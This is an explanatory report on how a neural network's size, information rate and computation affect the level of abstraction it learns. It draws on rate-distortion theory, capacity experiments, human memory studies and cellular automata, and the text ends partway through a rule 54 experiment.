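# How Model Size Affects the Level of Abstraction a Neural Network Learns

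## What capacity, compression and level of abstraction mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets using examples. Networks have anywhere from a few dozen of these numbers to more than a trillion, and researchers disagree about how size affects the kind of concept a network forms. One network might recognise a photograph of a tree using something like a general notion of trees, while another might use a collection of bark textures and leaf edges. The level of abstraction of a representation is how much case-specific detail it leaves out while keeping what many cases share.

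This report examines the claim that a learner with little capacity cannot keep every detail of its data, so training pushes it towards general, high-level concepts. A learner with ample capacity does not face this pressure and may use low-level detail instead.

The rival claim is that larger models learn more general concepts, because they can learn more of the possible solutions to a task and training favours the simplest of these. On this view, smaller models learn cruder regularities.

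*Alignment By Default*, an essay on whether AI systems might come to share human values without special effort, states the original claim clearly. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would need no concept of a tree, because it would carry all the detail forward from one moment to the next. Real systems cannot carry that much, so the essay predicts that they will rely on concepts that summarise what matters at a distance. For the rival claim, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge on a shared representation, and that a bias towards simplicity leads them to the simplest way of fitting the data. These are hypotheses, and convergence is not the same as abstraction, because two networks could agree closely on a very detailed representation.

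### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the answer on. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the units produce for a particular input.

Width is the number of units in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the whole network. The training loss measures error on the training examples, and training reduces it through many small changes to the weights. A network generalises when it performs correctly on examples that were not in its training data, and it memorises when it stores facts about individual training examples that do not help with new ones.

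### Four kinds of capacity

"Capacity" can mean at least four things, and the argument about small learners changes with each.

Storage capacity is the number of bits about a dataset that the weights can hold. Researchers estimate it by training networks on random data, where the only thing to learn is the examples themselves. Width limits how many separate dimensions a layer can use to describe an input. The information rate is how many bits about the current input pass from one layer to the next. It differs from width because a single high-precision activation can carry many bits, while a thousand activations that all rise and fall together carry hardly more than one of them. Computation is the number of steps the network can perform for each prediction. The forest argument in *Alignment By Default* concerns the information a system passes along, so it is mainly about information rate and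 only indirectly about storage capacity.

Networks with similar capacity can differ greatly in compression and depth. Suppose two networks have a million weights each. The first has a single set of weights that joins 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs. The second is a chain of 50 blocks, each of which uses 20,000 weights to narrow 1,000 numbers to 10 and then widen them to 1,000 again. The two networks can store roughly the same amount, but the second must pass every input through ten numbers, and it does its arithmetic in a hundred successive steps instead of one.

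Other designs separate storage from computation. Running the same layer ten times takes ten times the computation of running it once, but adds no weights. A mixture-of-experts network activates only some of its weights for any given input, so it has a lot of storage relative to the computation it does for each prediction.

### Why parameter count is a poor stand-in

Most studies of size report the parameter count because it is easy to read off. The count limits how much a network can store, but it does not show how much of that capacity a trained network uses. Statisticians therefore use an effective number of parameters, which is roughly how many independent adjustments the fitted model has made to its data. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a curve-fitting model with 100 parameters whose effective number is 2, 3 or 5, depending on how strongly the training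 penalises large values.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, estimated this quantity for small networks with one hidden layer. They flipped some of the training labels, retrained the network and measured how far its fitted values moved. The effective number is the sum of these sensitivities over all examples. With two yes-or-no inputs and labels unrelated to them, networks of 2, 5 and 10 hidden units had 9, 21 and 41 weights, but their effective numbers were 3.69, 3.74 and 3.73. The likely reason is that two yes-or-no inputs allow only four combinations, so four numbers are enough to describe any network's outputs.

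With two continuous inputs, the effective number of parameters depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under a light penalty the effective numbers were about 10, 22 and 39, close to the raw counts. Under a penalty ten times as strong they were about 5, 6 and 7. So the parameter count is sometimes a fair guide, but one has to know the data and the training procedure to tell when. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that nobody can derive the effective complexity of deep networks from their structure alone.

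A network can also have room to memorise its data and still generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. The parameter count, architecture and training settings were the same in both runs. Networks of different designs also generalised differently despite having similar parameter counts. A plain network with 1,735,178 parameters fitted the true labels perfectly too, but scored only 52.39% on new images.

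Large networks can fit random labels, which is evidence that their architecture and training method together do not confine them to simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if only simple functions were available, the training error on random labels would have stayed high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that guarantees of generalisation based on architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative.

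Keeping detail need not compete with finding general patterns, although the original claim assumes that it does. Dubova and Sloman (2023), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, illustrate this by fitting polynomials to 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line misses the bend. A polynomial of degree 20 passes through every point but swings wildly in between. One of degree 1,000 also passes through every point, but roughly follows the underlying curve. Dubova and Sloman call these constrained, sufficient and excess capacity, respectively. They concede that a cubic, which also counts as constrained, would do best, though a learner rarely knows the right form in advance. They also warn that excess capacity can fail badly.

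Extra parameters may even go with a simpler fit. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, looked at how sharply the training loss rises when the trained weights move in different directions. A steep rise means that the data have pinned that direction down; where the loss stays flat, they have not. If λᵢ is the curvature in direction i and z a positive constant, the effective dimensionality is

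N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z).

A steep direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and a flat one nearly 0. Maddox and colleagues widened the image network ResNet18 and found that, once it was wide enough to reach a low training loss, further widening lowered its effective dimensionality and improved its results on new images. Shape also mattered. In a second set of networks, wide and shallow ones overfitted, while added depth lowered the effective dimensionality. A weakness of the measure is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing what the network computes, and Maddox and colleagues compare only networks whose weights follow the same scheme.

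### Two kinds of compression

Compressing something means describing it in fewer bits. Discussions of network size often confuse two kinds of compression that a network might perform. Training compresses a dataset into the weights once, and may discard information about the training examples. The trained network then compresses each new input, such as an image or a sentence, into activations, and may discard some of that input's detail.

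The random-label experiment shows that a network can compress its input heavily without compressing the training labels. The network reduces thousands of pixel values to one of ten classes, but its weights must store an arbitrary label for each of 50,000 training images. At about 3.3 bits per label, that comes to some 166,000 bits, and no rule could shorten the list because the labels are random. A network that copies its input to its output is the opposite case, with weights that hold almost nothing about the dataset and activations that keep everything about the input.

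So a shortage of storage does not by itself force a network to drop detail from its inputs, though the two may still be connected. Maddox and colleagues cite Achille and Soatto, who found that networks with little information in their weights learn representations that stay the same under irrelevant changes to the input. That would give the original claim some support, though for information in the weights and not for parameter count.

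### Two levels of description of one gas

A litre of air at room temperature contains around 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A complete description of the air lists the position and velocity of each molecule. A shorter one gives only the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The ideal gas law relates these four quantities as PV = nRT, where R is a constant. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses this law as an example of how very large systems become simple. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, and it works well for finite amounts of real gas.

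Both descriptions are of the same gas. The short one predicts how the pressure changes if someone halves the volume at a constant temperature, but it is useless for finding a particular molecule. The long one contains the pressure only implicitly, so one has to calculate it from the motion of the molecules. *Alignment By Default* makes the same point about a molecular model of a forest, which contains the trees but requires a further step to pick them out. If a large network did work at a low level, it would still hold the high-level facts, but in a form that is harder to read and use.

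### Three tests of level

Nobody can read the level of a representation directly off a network's activations. Three questions are practical to ask.

- Which details of the input does the representation ignore? An experimenter changes one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the wording, and checks whether the activations move. Swapping two identical molecules leaves the pressure as it was.
- Does it treat superficially different cases alike? A general representation of trees should respond to a photograph of an oak, a child's drawing and perhaps the written word.
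- Does it describe parts or wholes? An edge or a patch of bark is a part; a tree is a whole, and a forest a larger one.

The answers can conflict. A detector of vertical edges ignores colour and responds in the same way to door frames and tree trunks, so it looks abstract on two counts, yet it describes only part of an object. A unit that responds only to one memorised photograph of an oak describes a whole object but does not generalise. The parity of an image, meaning whether its number of bright pixels is odd or even, groups half of all possible images together, however different they look, but it depends on every pixel, because switching any one of them between bright and dark reverses the parity.

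Treating different cases alike is of little use unless it works on new cases. The network trained on random labels gave the same answer for frogs and ships that happened to share a label, but its groupings of new images were no better than chance. A representation that gave the same response to every input would also pass the first two tests if they were applied carelessly, so experimenters also have to check that it keeps the information the task needs.

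The choice of measure also affects the rival claim that larger models converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways of scoring how similar two models' representations are. One counts how often both models place the same examples close together, and this score still grows with model size after calibration. The other, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall arrangement of the examples, and calibration largely removes its growth with size. The claim can therefore be true of which examples are placed close together but doubtful for the overall arrangement.

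### What a fair comparison of sizes holds fixed

Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into its architecture, data, task and learning rule. A comparison of model sizes should change one aspect of the architecture and keep the rest of the system fixed. The data matter especially because storage capacity is large or small only relative to what there is to store. For example, a network with ample capacity for 50,000 photographs has very little for the contents of a library. Training length matters too, since a network may fit its examples early and generalise only later.

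Each network size also needs its own tuning. The best step size for a narrow network may work badly for a wide one, and widening a network while keeping the usual starting weights can push it into the lazy regime, in which its internal features barely move from their random initial values. Without separate tuning, researchers may mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of size.

Ideally the networks should also reach the same training loss. After equal training, a larger network usually has a lower loss, so any difference in its concepts may come from having learned more of the task. Maddox and colleagues prefer to compare networks with equal training loss because a lower effective dimensionality then means better compression of the dataset at the same accuracy. But matching the loss conflicts with matching the length of training, because the larger network generally has to stop sooner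 to match the smaller one. Experimenters can report both comparisons, but few do, and the cost of repeated training runs often rules it out for the largest models.

"Size" can mean different things at different points on the same graph. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined experiments in which test error fell, rose and then fell again as the parameter count grew. In the experiment with decision trees, the count rose at first because a single tree gained more leaves. When the tree could grow no further, the experimenters added more trees and averaged their predictions, and the second fall in error began exactly there. Decision trees are not neural networks, but the same problem arises when comparing a family of language models in which the bigger members are wider, deeper and trained on more text.

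## Limited information: why a narrow channel must drop detail

The original claim is best supported when capacity means information rate. When an input contains more bits than can pass from one stage of a system to the next, some detail must be lost. Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the smallest loss any system could achieve at a given rate. Engineers use it to design file formats. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, give the example of MP3, which stores sound in roughly a tenth of the bits, partly because most sounds follow regular patterns and partly because the format leaves out distinctions people can hardly hear.

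### The rate–distortion function

A channel is anything that turns an input X into an output Z, such as a telephone line, a person's memory or a layer of a network. The mutual information between the two is

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and output. It measures, in bits, how much one learns about the input by seeing the output, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. A distortion function d(x,z) sets the cost of receiving z when the input was x. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define the rate–distortion function as

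R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Z) over all channels whose average distortion is at most D.

R(D) is the fewest bits per input needed to keep the average distortion at or below D. Conversely, the distortion–rate function D(R) is the lowest average distortion achievable with R bits per input. Each additional bit reduces the distortion by less than the one before.

Besides the rate, these formulas depend on how common each input is and how heavily each error is penalized. They contain no term for abstraction, so any abstract categories that appear must result from the input frequencies or the error penalties.

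### Four animals and one bit

Suppose a sender sees one of four equally likely animals (a robin, a sparrow, a trout or a salmon) and a receiver has to name it. The penalty is 1 for confusing the two birds or the two fish, and 10 for confusing a bird with a fish. With two bits, the sender can give each animal its own signal, so the penalty is 0.

With one bit, the sender has two signals for four animals. If one signal means "bird" and the other "fish", the receiver has to guess the species and is wrong half the time, for an average penalty of 0.5. The sender could instead use one signal for the robin and the trout and the other for the sparrow and the salmon. The receiver would still be wrong half the time, but each mistake would carry a penalty of 10, so the average would be 5. Both codes use one bit, but only the first groups the animals in a way that people would call a concept.

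If every confusion instead carries a penalty of 1, every way of pairing the animals has an average penalty of 0.5, so grouping them into birds and fish is no better than any other pairing. The limit forces the loss of one bit out of two whatever the penalties are, and the penalties determine which information is lost.

These figures assume one yes-or-no signal per animal. The rate–distortion function also covers codes that encode long runs of animals together, which achieve lower average penalties. At one bit per animal, the lowest possible average penalty is about 0.42 with the original penalties and about 0.19 when every confusion has a penalty of 1. With equal penalties, the best code names the right animal about 81% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three, so it forms no categories. A shortage of bits therefore leads to useful categories only when some confusions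 have smaller penalties than others.

A three-bit channel has one bit more than the task needs. The sender could use the extra bit to report whether the animal is moving, or leave it unused, without losing any information the task needs. The original claim is right that a system with a high information rate can keep low-level detail, but whether it does depends on something other than the rate, such as its training.

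### A decision-maker who pays for information

Naming an animal is one kind of action, and the same mathematics covers others. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, consider an agent that observes a situation s and then takes an action a. Its policy p(a|s) is the probability of each action in each situation, and U(s,a) is the utility of the result. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

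Σ p(s) p(a|s) U(s,a) − (1/β) I(S;A).

The sum is the average utility. The mutual information I(S;A) measures how closely the agent's actions depend on the situation, and 1/β is the price of that information. The solution is

p(a|s) = p(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all situations.

One can think of p(a) as the agent's habits. In each situation, the agent shifts from these habits towards the actions that are worth most there, and β sets how far. Averaging the agent's behaviour p(a|s) over all situations gives p(a), so each depends on the other. To find them, one guesses p(a), calculates p(a|s) from it, averages the result to get a new p(a), and repeats until both stop changing.

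When β is very large, the exponential makes the best action in each situation dominate. As β approaches zero, exp(βU) approaches 1 for every action, so the policy becomes the same in every situation, and the agent always does whatever works best on average. In between, two situations merge when the difference in what they call for is worth less than the information needed to tell them apart. The solution for the four animals, with utility equal to minus the cost, looks like this:

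| β | Right species | Other species of the same class | Wrong class | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.94 bits |
| 0.5 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 0.97 bits |
| 0.05 | 32% | 30% | 38% | 0.04 bits |

At β = 0.5, the agent often mistakes a robin for a sparrow but rarely for a fish. At β = 0.05, it guesses almost at random.

Genewein and Braun ran two simulations of this kind. In one, an agent faces two equally likely tasks with the same four actions. One action earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, a third earns 0.7 in both, and the last earns nothing. At β = 100, the agent takes the best action for each task and earns 1 on average. At β = 1, it always takes the 0.7 action. As β falls and information is penalised more heavily, the agent first matches the specialised actions to the tasks less reliably, then switches abruptly to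 the 0.7 action.

In the other simulation, an action is a pattern of black and white cells on a three-by-three grid, and there are three tasks. Task A gives a reward of 1 per black cell if one row and one column are completely white, so the maximum is 4. Task B gives 4 for any pattern with exactly four black cells. Task C gives 1 per black cell if their number is even, so the maximum is 8. At β = 10, the agent gets the maximum reward in every task, but it uses the same patterns for A and B, although many others would also get the maximum in B. At β = 0.1, it uses those patterns for C as well, where they get only half the maximum reward.

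The agent lost nothing by merging A and B, because every pattern that is best for A is also best for B. Even a small penalty on information was enough to make the agent merge them. Without a penalty, it would have no reason to either merge them or keep them apart, just as the sender with three bits had no reason to use or ignore the third.

### Choosing a level, and shaping perception

*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) extended this to several levels of abstraction. It simulated a shop's recommendation system that is told which of 13 items a customer has bought. Recommending the best match for that item, such as a sleeve for a laptop, scores 3. Recommending the best-seller in the item's category (e.g. computers) scores 2.2, and recommending the best-seller in a broader group (e.g. electrical goods) scores 1.6.

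At β = 1.3, the system recommended the category best-seller for all but three items. As β rose from zero, it moved from one response for everything towards specific recommendations. Its behaviour stayed similar over long stretches of β, with sharp changes between them, and most of these stretches corresponded to a level of abstraction. Genewein and colleagues stress that the groupings came from the utilities, not from any measure of how similar the items are. But they wrote the categories into the utilities by hand, so the simulation shows how an information limit affects which ready-made level a system uses, not that a system can discover categories for itself.

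Genewein and colleagues' second simulation added a separate stage for perception. A predator sees animals of nine sizes, grouped into small, medium and large. It can hunt the small and medium ones but must flee from the large ones. Ambushes work equally well on small and medium prey, sneaking up works better on small prey, and some hunting methods suit only one size. The researchers compared an ordinary noisy sensor, which blurs neighbouring sizes, with a perceptual stage optimised together with the choice of action. Both passed on about 2 bits of information.

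The optimised stage used most of its 2 bits to tell the small animals apart and to separate medium animals from large ones. It did not distinguish sizes within the medium or large group, because the predator would gain nothing by treating animals in the same group differently.

Genewein and colleagues then made the penalty on information ten times as large at the action stage and left it unchanged at the perceptual stage. The predator stopped using different methods for small and medium prey, and its perception now separated only predators from prey. So a limit at a later stage can make a representation more abstract, even when the penalty at its own stage has not changed. In a neural network, a wide layer might similarly hold a coarse representation because later layers cannot use a finer one. Genewein and colleagues had no proof that their calculation for two stages always finds the best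 solution, so the exact groupings are less certain than those for a single stage.

All these calculations describe the best possible use of limited information, and a real learner may fall short of it. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent with three actions whose expected rewards were −1, 0 and 1, each with some uncertainty. When the penalty for using information was low, the agent tried all three, depending on which seemed best given its uncertain beliefs. As the penalty rose to moderate levels, it dropped the worst action, then the middle one, leaving only the one that was best on average. When the penalty was very high, it chose at random.

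In theory, the policy should have kept to the single best action, since always doing the same thing requires no information. It probably failed to do so because the algorithm starts from random choice and runs for a fixed number of rounds, which is too few when each round changes the policy only slightly. In practice, a severe limit may therefore produce noise instead of the simple general rule expected in theory.

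A limit can also apply to how much an agent learns about its environment, as opposed to how much it uses in each decision. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues review algorithms that aim for a simplified model of the environment, one that takes fewer bits of experience to identify. Over K episodes of H steps each, the reward that such a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start is on average at most

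√(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R),

where R is the number of bits it can acquire, D(R) is the lowest distortion possible with that many bits, and Γ is a constant. A larger R lowers the second term, because the model is more accurate, but it raises the first, because there is more to find out. This is only an upper bound, but it suggests that detail has a price even for a learner with room to keep it.

### Categories in human perception and memory

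People cannot remember everything they see, and their errors resemble those of an efficient channel. In one experiment that Bates and Jacobs describe, people memorized drawings of plants with leaves of different widths. They did better when most of the widths were near the average than when the widths were spread evenly over the range. A channel with a fixed capacity would show the same difference, because common values take fewer bits to encode.

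People's errors also depended on which mistakes mattered most. Some participants had first learned to sort the plants by leaf width, with leaf angle irrelevant. In a later memory test, they made smaller errors on width and larger ones on angle. In another experiment, people judged the loudness of tones. Those who lost more points for guessing too high than too low made fewer overestimates and more underestimates than those who faced equal penalties.

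Bates and Jacobs give two reasons why memory drifts towards categories. First, if most of the things a person sees fall into clusters, a guess near the middle of the right cluster is rarely far off. Second, if mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one is much worse than mixing up two edible plants, a person who can store only a few bits does best to remember which kind it was. In both cases, the best response at low capacity is the typical member of the category, and individual details return as capacity grows.

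The human evidence for this last step is mostly indirect, because an experimenter cannot give someone a larger memory. The plant and tone experiments changed the stimuli or the rewards, not capacity. Other studies vary how many things people have to remember, or for how long. *Efficient Data Compression Leads to Categorical Bias in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (Bates and Jacobs, 2019) cites one in which people studied up to 16 pictures from each category. Recognition got worse as the number of pictures per category rose. It also depended on whether the pictures showed conceptually different kinds of object, while visual differences did not predict it.

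In the same paper, Bates and Jacobs tested the idea in neural networks, where they could vary capacity directly. Their network compressed an image into a memory code. One part of the network reconstructed the image from this code, and another judged its category. A penalty during training controlled how many bits the code carried about the image. The code had 500 units for drawings of plants and 1,000 for photographs of apples, tomatoes and bananas, whatever its capacity, so any difference between the networks came from how much information the code carried rather than its number of units.

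At low capacity, the network reconstructed every plant on the same side of the category boundary as nearly the same plant, and it reconstructed fruit as the average apple, the average tomato or the average banana. At medium capacity, its reconstructions began to show different varieties of each fruit, and at high capacity they included most of the individual detail. The original claim predicts this pattern. But training supplied the categories and, in the plant experiment, heavily penalised mistakes about them. The results are therefore good evidence that a network with limited capacity keeps what the task rewards, but weaker evidence that it would find the categories without being given them.

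### Starting with a short memory

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that limits on memory help children learn languages. A child who retains only a few pieces of each sentence has fewer possible patterns to consider and may find the parts of words and phrases more easily. As memory matures, the child can build on these parts. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) reviews the evidence for this "less is more" hypothesis. Children, unlike adults, tend to turn inconsistent input into a regular rule, and adults learn artificial languages better if they hear simplified input first.

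Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments appeared to show the same effect in neural networks. He trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, to predict the next word in a small artificial language with nested clauses. The networks failed when they started with the whole language and their full memory. They succeeded when Elman erased their memory every few words at first and then lengthened the interval, or when he kept their memory intact but started with simple sentences. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) treats these as separate hypotheses, one about the order of the material and the other about the learner's limited capacity.

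In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the benefit of starting small. Their recurrent networks learned similar languages without any initial restriction. When Rohde and Plaut made the languages more like English, by adding constraints based on meaning to the grammatical ones, starting small made learning worse. Elman's result may therefore have depended on details of his training procedure.

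Researchers have recently returned to the question with transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer can normally draw on every earlier word in its input equally well. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers learned language better when this access faded with distance, roughly as human working memory does, but became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. The limit stayed the same throughout training, whereas the memory of Elman's network grew. The experiment therefore supports a permanent preference for recent words, but does not settle whether starting small helps.

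A direct test would compare a memory that expands during training with one that shrinks. *Beyond Static and Linear* makes that comparison for transformers, but it evaluates them by how well they match human reading times. A model could match those times closely without learning more general rules.

### Capacity and compositional language

Neural networks can also develop languages of their own. In a typical experiment, one network sees an object and sends a string of symbols to another, which has to pick out the object. Training rewards both networks when the second succeeds. The language is compositional if parts of a message have their own meanings, such as one symbol for colour and another for shape. The networks could instead use an unrelated code for each object, but this wouldn't work for new combinations of colour and shape. Compositionality is a form of abstraction because a symbol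 for "red" has to leave out everything else about the object.

Limiting either the messages or the networks' capacity might push networks towards reusable parts. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) expected a middle range of network capacity and message bandwidth to favour compositional languages. They thought too little of either would make such a language impossible to learn, and too much would remove the pressure to find one. They found evidence for the lower end of this range but not for the upper end, which they left as an open question.

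The upper end of the capacity range matters most for the original claim, because that is where extra capacity should start to replace general structure with memorised codes. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) cites Resnick and colleagues for showing that too much capacity has this effect. But according to their own summary, they looked for the effect and did not see it. Their result does not rule out the effect in still larger networks, but it does not support the idea that a compositional language needs a small network.

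### Networks with noise and bottlenecks

If excess capacity lets networks memorise, restricting it should stop the memorising and might also improve what they learn. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions in *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*, using the image networks from Zhang and colleagues' experiments on random data. They trained some networks on the CIFAR10 photographs and others on images of random pixels. They then restricted the networks in three ways: by adding random noise to the activations, by narrowing the first layer, and by using units whose output stays between 0 and 1.

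Narrowing the first layer had no effect on its own. Tsvetkov and colleagues cut it from 96 filters to 2 in one design and from 200 to 8 in the other, and the networks still learned the random images perfectly. Restricting the range of the units' outputs made no difference either. With enough noise, however, the networks' accuracy on the random images they had trained on fell to chance, while their accuracy on the photographs dropped only slightly. A narrow first layer strengthened the effect of noise, most clearly at moderate noise levels.

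Part of the explanation is that a narrow layer can still have a high information rate. Each activation is a 32-bit number, so two filters can pass on 64 bits at each position in the image, while a pixel in an ordinary colour photograph takes only 24. Tsvetkov and colleagues point out that this precision makes the capacity of their bottleneck hard to estimate. Adding noise limits the rate directly. If a unit's signal has variance S and the added Gaussian noise has variance N, the unit can transmit at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, which is half a bit when the two variances are equal. When each unit carries so little, the number of units starts to limit how much information the layer can transmit.

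Tsvetkov and colleagues tested whether noise simply makes noisy-looking images hard to learn by keeping the noise high and reducing the number of images and classes. The fewer there were, the better the networks learned the random images. So the noise had limited how much the networks could memorise, without preventing them from learning random images. Limiting the information passing through a network also reduced the amount of arbitrary data that training could store in it, which suggests that these two kinds of capacity are linked.

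The restricted networks did not reliably generalise better. Tsvetkov and colleagues tested them on photographs with two kinds of distortion absent from training. With ordinary units, the network without internal noise did best overall. With units limited to outputs between 0 and 1, moderate noise helped a little on lightly distorted images, and adding the bottleneck extended the advantage somewhat. Handling distorted images is only one sign of abstraction, but a network that had learned the general shape of a frog or a ship should have done better at it.

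Arpit and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of noise does little to prevent memorisation. Tsvetkov and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the strength of the noise, since the effect became clear only at about twice the highest level in the earlier study. Arpit and colleagues had also used real images with random labels instead of random images. In a follow-up, *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) confirmed that people are very poor at learning random patterns, even when there are only a few. Noise was again the only restriction that could by itself reduce the networks' performance on random data to chance, and the restricted networks again improved little on unfamiliar kinds of image.

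## Limited computation: simulating the parts or learning the patterns

Noise and bottlenecks limit what a network can pass on about its input. A network can also receive the whole input but have too few computation steps to work out what follows from it. Under the original claim, fewer steps should lead to more abstract concepts, and extra computation should let a network work at a lower level of abstraction. This is true of some systems, because simulating every part takes many steps but very little knowledge.

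### Conway's Game of Life

The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. The whole rule fits in a table of 18 yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of the cell's state and its number of live neighbours.

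Recognisable objects appear on the grid as the rule runs. A block is a square of four live cells that never changes. A blinker is a row of three that switches between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Some larger structures, called glider guns, send out gliders endlessly.

Suppose an observer sees the starting grid and has to predict the grid 1,000 steps later. With enough computation, the observer can apply the rule 1,000 times. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, that takes a billion cell updates. An observer limited to a few million updates needs another method, such as predicting how whole patterns move. A lone glider will be 250 cells further along its diagonal, which takes one division to calculate. This observer uses higher-level concepts and needs to know far more than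 the rule, including what a glider looks like at each stage and in each direction, how fast it moves, and what happens when it hits a block or another glider.

### Description length under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. They then add a time limit. The best program is

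P* = the program P in 𝒫_T that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here X is the data, treated as a random string of n bits, and P is a program that assigns a probability P(X) to every possible string. |P| is the program's length in bits, and E is the average over X. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the program. For example, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. 𝒫_T contains only the programs that finish within T(n) steps. The two parts of the minimum are

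S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

A string of n coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than a very short one that assigns every outcome the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could describe that string by its seed and the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps no greater than some power of the length), the string has nearly n bits of entropy and hardly any epiplexity. Limited computation can therefore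 make structure look like noise without leading the observer to learn other concepts instead.

Extra time never increases the total S_T + H_T, since every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. The epiplexity alone can rise or fall. Suppose that only three programs are available to predict 1,000 cells of a cellular automaton, the general name for a grid or row of cells that follows a fixed local rule like Conway's. The figures are invented:

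| Program | Steps needed | Program length (bits) | Left unexplained (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every cell | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Track known patterns | 10,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Apply the rule repeatedly | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

As the time limit increases, the total falls from 1,020 to 500 to 50, but the epiplexity rises from 20 to 300 and then falls to 50.

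Finzi and colleagues use this difference to define emergence. Let Φ be one application of the update rule to a random starting state X with n cells, and Φᵏ be k applications. Take two time limits, T₁ and T₂, where T₁ becomes a vanishing fraction of T₂ as n grows. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if, for some choice of k that may depend on n,

S_T₁(Φ(X) | X, n) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X, n) = Θ(1) and

S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X, n, k) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X, n, k) = ω(1).

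The program receives everything after the vertical bar as input. Θ(1) means the difference stays within fixed bounds as the system grows, and ω(1) means it eventually exceeds any bound. Both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and this gap keeps widening as the system grows.

The Game of Life appears to fit Finzi and colleagues' definition, because the cell rule is enough to compute one step, while larger grids contain more kinds of pattern for the time-limited observer to learn. They have not proved that it fits, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour.

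### Predicting rule 54

Instead of a proof, they offer an experiment with a simpler system. An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 54, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 001, 010, 100 or 101, and otherwise 0. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide, like gliders.

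Finzi and colleagues first compared three rules by training transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 is periodic, and the networks soon predicted it as well as possible, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. With rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the data had the maximum entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

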